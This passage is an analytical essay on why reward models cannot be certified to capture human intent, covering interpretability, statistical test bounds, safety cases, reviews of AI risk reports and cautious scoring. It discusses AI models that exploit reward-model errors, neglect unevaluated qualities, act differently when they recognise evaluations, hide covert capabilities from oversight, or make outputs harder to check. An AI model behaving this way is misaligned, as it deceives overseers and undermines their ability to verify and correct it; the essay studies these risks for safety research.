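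A larger obstacle is that nobody can write down the property to prove. Agarwal compares alignment with certifying medical devices and aircraft controls, where engineers define a target, measure the distance from it and justify a tolerance. There is no such target for human intent, so a claim that a system is "99% aligned" has no definite meaning. If developers had an exact definition of what people want, they could use it as the reward and wouldn't need a reward model.

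Researchers can state properties narrower than capturing human intent, such as that renaming a variable never changes a program's score by more than 0.1. Some program flaws, such as reading past the end of a list, also have exact definitions. But where a definition exists, checking the program itself is often easier than proving something about the reward model.

ARC has worked on heuristic explanations, which are meant to give good estimates where proofs are impractical. Suppose a reward model gives a disastrously high score only when two internal signals are both active, and each is active on one input in 10,000. If the signals are independent, a reasonable estimate is that both are active on one input in 100 million. If someone finds from the weights that both copy the same earlier signal, the estimate rises to one in 10,000. A thousand random tests would miss a failure that common about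 90 percent of the time, so the explanation reveals a risk that testing probably would not. The estimate can change again if someone discovers more structure in the model, and it applies only to inputs from the assumed source.

Someone still has to define "disastrously high". ARC's work on anomaly detection partly avoids this by checking whether a model reached its output for the same reason as in trusted cases. This requires no formula for intent and could catch a reward model that changes its method on unfamiliar outputs. But a reward model that tracks approval gives every high score because evaluators would like the output, so there would be no anomaly to detect.

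### What the laboratories are pursuing

The adding circuit sets a standard that no one has met for a large language model. Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now favors research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

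One reason to look for internal evidence is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Standard reward models have never written out their reasoning, since they output only a number.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

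These priorities make sense for catching misbehavior in deployed systems, but they affect what kind of internal evidence will be available. A full account of a mechanism can justify trust in cases nobody has checked, as with the adding circuit. But researchers have to validate text descriptions on cases where they know roughly what the description should contain, so the regress remains. Still, AI agents equipped with the new tools could find the hidden objective in a model like the one from Anthropic's auditing game without its training data, which the successful human teams had relied on. A description that mentions an unfamiliar vulnerability could also help reviewers find the flaw, and once they confirm it, the program is checkable.

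Some researchers think full understanding is closer than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. After ordinary improvements to the design of one well-known image model, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls his view a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with trillions of parameters. If it holds, tracing how a reward model computes its scores could become much easier. But people usually interpret a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it, so someone would still have to work out whether a neuron labeled "convincing proof" detects valid proofs or merely convincing ones.

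### The assumption that remains

Internal evidence weakens the assumption that developers need, but it doesn't remove it. With scores alone, they must assume that a reward model's accuracy carries over to outputs no one can check. With access to its workings, they can divide that into two claims:

P(score tracks quality on research plans) = P(the direction still represents quality there) × P(the score follows that direction there, if it does represent quality)

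Suppose the two probabilities on the right are 0.6 and 0.5, so their product is 0.30. Researchers can test the second claim directly on research plans by changing the activations. If the tests go well and the second probability rises to 0.95, the product rises to 0.57. More interventions of this kind cannot raise it above 0.6.

The first probability depends on evidence about what the direction represents. Researchers can gather some of that evidence by withholding labels, as Mallen and colleagues did, or by testing the probe on cases that no one could check before but that someone has since settled. Both kinds of evidence come from questions that someone could eventually answer.

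How much developers still have to assume depends on the mechanism. For the imagined check on list lengths, they need only assume that lists work the same way in programs no one has reviewed, which nobody doubts. For a direction that seems to pick out good ten-year research plans, they would have to assume that whatever it detects in plans people can judge also makes plans people can't judge succeed. That is almost as much as they had to assume about the scores.

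## What assurance is possible without certification?

Developers who can't certify that a reward model captures human intent on outputs no one can check can still support weaker claims about it and use it in ways that limit the damage if it is wrong. Each weaker claim depends on a condition. Developers can make that condition true for the firmest claims by the way they run their tests, but they can only judge whether it is true for the loosest ones.

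### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose testers draw 3,000 outputs at random from those a reward model will score, check them all, and find no serious error. The true error rate, p, might still be above zero. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5 percent if p is 0.1 percent and smaller if p is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is at most 0.1 percent. In general, after n tests without a failure,

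95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure would raise it to about 4.7.

This bound doesn't depend on how the reward model works, but it does depend on where the outputs came from. If no output is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the bound, or 1 percent. No multiple of the bound applies to outputs that no one can check, because they have no chance of appearing in a graded sample.

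Developers can still bound the overall failure rate by assuming that the reward model fails on every uncheckable output. If 2 percent of the outputs in use are uncheckable, the total failure rate, including failures on checkable outputs, is at most about 2.1 percent. This bound needs no assumption about transfer, but developers must know which outputs are uncheckable, and people can misjudge this. For example, the raters who marked faulty ChatGPT training data "flawless" presumably thought they could check it.

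### A limit on behaving differently

Santos-Grueiro, whose theorem describes agents that no test can tell apart, also derives a limit on how much one agent's behavior can differ between evaluation and deployment. An agent can behave differently in the two settings only if something it observes helps it tell them apart. Let I be the amount of information that its observations carry about the setting, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If both settings are equally likely, I is 0 when the observations reveal nothing and ln 2, about 0.69, when they reveal the setting completely. Let V be the largest difference between the settings in the probability of any set of actions, so that V lies between 0 and 1. Corollary 1 is then

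V ≤ √(2I)

The proof assumes that the setting affects the agent's action only through what the agent observes, so the action can't carry more information about the setting than the observations do. If I is 0.005, V is at most √0.01 = 0.1.

To get a sense of these amounts, suppose the only clue is a yes-or-no sign that is equally reliable in both settings:

| How often the sign identifies the setting | I (nats) | Limit on V |
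|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1.18 (no limit) |

The bound is most useful when anyone can recognize an agent's failures from its actions, such as deleting a customer's files. If the agent deleted files in 0.1 percent of evaluation runs and V is at most 0.1, it will do so in at most 10.1 percent of deployment runs. This guarantee is loose, but developers can tighten it by making the tests resemble real use.

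Measuring I is harder than reducing it. Developers could train a classifier to guess the setting from what the agent sees. The bound requires an upper limit on I, but the classifier's success would give only a lower limit, because a better classifier, or the agent itself, might find a clue that the first one missed.

The same mathematics gives no useful limit for a reward model that can tell checkable outputs from uncheckable ones, and the two can look as different as a sorting program and a ten-year research plan. If checkable and uncheckable outputs are the two settings and scores replace actions, such a model has an I near 0.69. This gives a limit of 1.18 on a quantity that never exceeds 1.

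Even a small V would show only that the reward model gives a similar mix of scores in both settings. Suppose half of all research plans are good and half are bad, and R scores the good ones 1 and the bad ones −1. If R′ swaps the two scores, it produces the same mix and has the same V, but it ranks every good plan below every bad one. Unlike an agent's deletion of files, which is a failure whatever else is true, a score is wrong only if it doesn't match the quality of the output.

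### Claims with an "if" in front

Developers can make claims about accuracy on uncheckable outputs only by adding a condition they can't test directly. For example, they might claim that the reward model will rank at least 80 percent of pairs of these outputs correctly if its accuracy transfers to them as it did in a set of stand-in experiments.

The number of boundaries in those experiments matters more than the number of outputs. Suppose a reward model stayed above 80 percent accuracy beyond 30 different stand-in boundaries. Each boundary counts as one trial, because the uncertainty is about how accuracy changes from one boundary to another. The 3/n rule therefore gives an upper bound of 10 percent on the chance of failure at the next boundary, even if researchers graded 10,000 outputs beyond each of the 30. This bound applies to the real horizon only if that horizon is like a random draw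 from the same collection of boundaries, and nobody drew it at random. Someone who rejects the conclusion can still name the condition they doubt and propose an experiment about it.

Engineers in other industries organize such arguments into safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes these as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk, based on evidence. OpenAI thinks such documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, since new and complex behavior emerges at each level of AI capability.

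A safety case for training a language model against a reward model for code might include these lines:

| Claim | Evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Serious scoring errors on ordinary programs are rarer than 0.1 percent. | 3,000 clean random tests | Training produces programs like those in the tests, and the reviewers' labels are right. |
| The score falls when the model detects a vulnerability. | Changes to the model's activations | The direction that researchers changed still represents vulnerabilities in programs no one can review. |
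| A vulnerability that everyone misses will do little harm. | Trials of the sandbox and monitoring | Someone notices the damage before it spreads. |

Writing the case this way shows that the first claim weakens as training changes the programs the language model writes, so testers need to draw new samples during training. It also shows that the third claim could hold even if the second were false.

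OpenAI relies on that kind of separation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduces safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It combines these with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. If a sandbox would contain a misaligned model, the argument for running a model there needn't show that the model is aligned.

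Imprecise claims weaken even a structured argument. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too high-level to verify or disprove. For example, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence before anyone concentrates on auditing safety cases. For reward models, that would mean publishing the stand-in experiments that failed as well as the ones that worked. Otherwise, the 30 successes in the example might have been selected from 50 experiments.

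### A verdict that rested on limited ability

The loosest kind of assurance is an overall judgment based on many pieces of evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine oversight. Other claims depend on this one, because finding no misbehavior is weak evidence if a model could have hidden it. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes and that models recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

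Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

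METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May, when it examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model couldn't do such research.

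A model's limited ability is a legitimate reason to expect little harm, but only while it remains limited. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An argument that a language model is too weak to exploit its reward model would likewise have to be made again for each stronger language model, and it would not show whether the reward model captures intent.

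### Why optimization finds the errors

Random tests can miss a rare reward model error that training then makes common. Suppose one reply in a million contains a trick that earns a higher score than any honest reply. Three thousand random tests would miss it 99.7 percent of the time. A training run that generates ten million replies would produce about ten with the trick, and their high scores would lead training to make such replies more common. If each update doubled their odds, 20 updates would take them from one in a million to about half of all replies.

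The search can also go wrong without any rare trick, because a language model that works for a score neglects whatever the score leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a model from economics in which employees shift effort toward the tasks their employer can measure. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
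2. The evaluation covers only some of them.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources.
5. If the agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

The agent divides its effort according to how much weight each dimension carries:

weight on an evaluated dimension = λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

weight on an unevaluated dimension = (1 − λ) × w

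Here w is how much the designers care about the dimension and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' own goals, drives the agent's behavior. Wang and Huang assume diminishing returns to effort and prove from the first four axioms that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the designers would want, and usually puts in less.

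Suppose a program's quality has two dimensions, readability and security, and the evaluation covers only readability. Let w and r be 1, let quality on each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it, and give the agent 100 units of effort.

| λ | Effort on readability | Effort on security | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

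The fifth axiom implies that agents with many tools are even harder to evaluate. If a tenth of all pairs of tools interact, 20 tools create at least 39 dimensions of quality and 200 tools create at least 2,190. An evaluation that covers one dimension per tool would cover at most 51 percent of the dimensions with 20 tools and 9 percent with 200. Coverage falls toward zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

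Wang and Huang ran no experiments, and their model describes an agent's effort, not how a reward model reaches its scores. They also assume much of their result, because their weighting formula gives less weight to unevaluated dimensions. They acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when dimensions improve together, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

A more serious problem is the claim that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. If the score were the designers' own weighted sum of every dimension, maximizing it would lead the agent to divide its effort exactly as they wished. Effort is misdirected when some dimension doesn't affect the score, or affects it by the wrong amount. The second axiom therefore assumes, for any given reward model, the failure that developers are trying to detect. That assumption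 is plausible for outputs beyond the horizon. A reward model that tracks approval gives no weight to a vulnerability that no evaluator would notice, so training on its scores gives a language model no incentive to avoid one.

Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a complete proof, that beyond some level of capability an agent will put effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate. Training would then push more outputs past the horizon.

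### Searching less

Developers can reduce this danger by optimizing less. Best-of-N sampling can select a badly overrated reply only if at least one of the N replies is badly overrated, so the chance of selecting one is at most N times the rate for a single reply. If random tests have put that rate below 0.1 percent, best-of-4 selects such a reply at most 0.4 percent of the time and best-of-16 at most 1.6 percent. Nobody knows the single-reply rate on uncheckable outputs, but best-of-4 can at most quadruple it.

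Reinforcement learning has no such simple cap, because each update builds on the last. Developers can penalize drift from the starting model or stop training early, but for outputs no one can check, they would have to guess the right limit from tasks they can check.

Theory supports restricting which policies an agent can choose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if a policy that scores higher on it than another policy never scores lower on the true reward. If an agent may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, this is impossible unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs of rewards always exist.

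Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot only has to choose which rooms to clean, a stand-in reward that counts just the attic and bedroom is safe. One that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. They suggest that learned rewards may be better as aids to training than as goals to maximize. They also call their definition conservative, since a stand-in reward fails it if there is even one case where that reward rises while the true reward falls. They leave open how safe a hackable reward might be under limited optimization.

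### Scoring cautiously and declining to score

Training several reward models gives developers a warning sign, because the models often disagree on unfamiliar outputs, as Eisenstein and colleagues found. A cautious system can use the lowest score instead of the average. The scores here are differences from one reference reply:

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
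| A: sound | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| B: exploits an error in model 1 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| C: has a flaw that all the labelers miss | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Averaging the three reward models' scores ranks B above A, while taking the lowest score correctly ranks A above B. But C comes first either way, because all three models learned from labelers with the same blind spot. To correct that, developers would need models trained on labels from people who make different mistakes.

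The system can also abstain, giving no score when the models' scores differ by more than a set amount or when an output looks unlike anything in the tests. With a threshold of 1 point, it would abstain on B but score C with apparent confidence.

If a reward model's abstention counts as zero during training and bad replies normally earn −2, a language model can gain by writing replies strange enough to make the reward model abstain. Developers can avoid this by leaving those replies out of the update. In ordinary use, the system can pass the case to a person, which helps when the reward model is unsure about something a person can check. When nobody can check it, the system can only do nothing or do something small enough to undo.

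This is why high-stakes uses should be limited to outputs people can check. A research funder could let a reward model choose 20 of 200 plans for three-month pilot studies, then have experts examine the results before committing ten years of funding. A software company could accept uncheckable code in a script that runs once in a sandbox, but not in a bank's login page. The earlier bound of 2.1 percent is then easier to accept, because the 2 percent that might all be wrong would be cases where an error would do little harm.

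### Does caution give up too much?

Critics can object that such limits remove the main benefit of advanced AI. If people use only the outputs they can check, they gain little from a system's ability to surpass its evaluators.

Checking an output is often much easier than producing it. People can multiply two factors they could never have found, run a program they couldn't have written, or test a drug they wouldn't have thought of. Restricting use to checkable outputs still allows all of these, and it allows more as critics, proofs and better instruments extend what people can check. The objection therefore applies only to outputs that are both valuable and uncheckable, such as the ten-year plan.

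For those, the answer depends on the stakes and on how likely the reward model is to track quality. Suppose the funder expects these results, in arbitrary units:

| Policy | If scores track quality | If scores track approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the top plans in full | +10 | −30 |
| Run pilots first | +6 | −3 |

Full funding has a higher expected value than pilots only if the probability that scores track quality is above 87 percent. At 83 percent, the figure reached earlier with improved tests, pilots are worth 4.5 on average and full funding 3.3. If full funding could lose 100 instead of 30, the threshold would rise to 96 percent.

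Pilots offer less protection against flaws that would appear only in a plan's eighth year. If such flaws raise the loss after a pilot from 3 to 20, while full funding still risks a loss of 30, the threshold for full funding falls to 71 percent. Because 83 percent exceeds that, the critics would be right to fund the plans in full.
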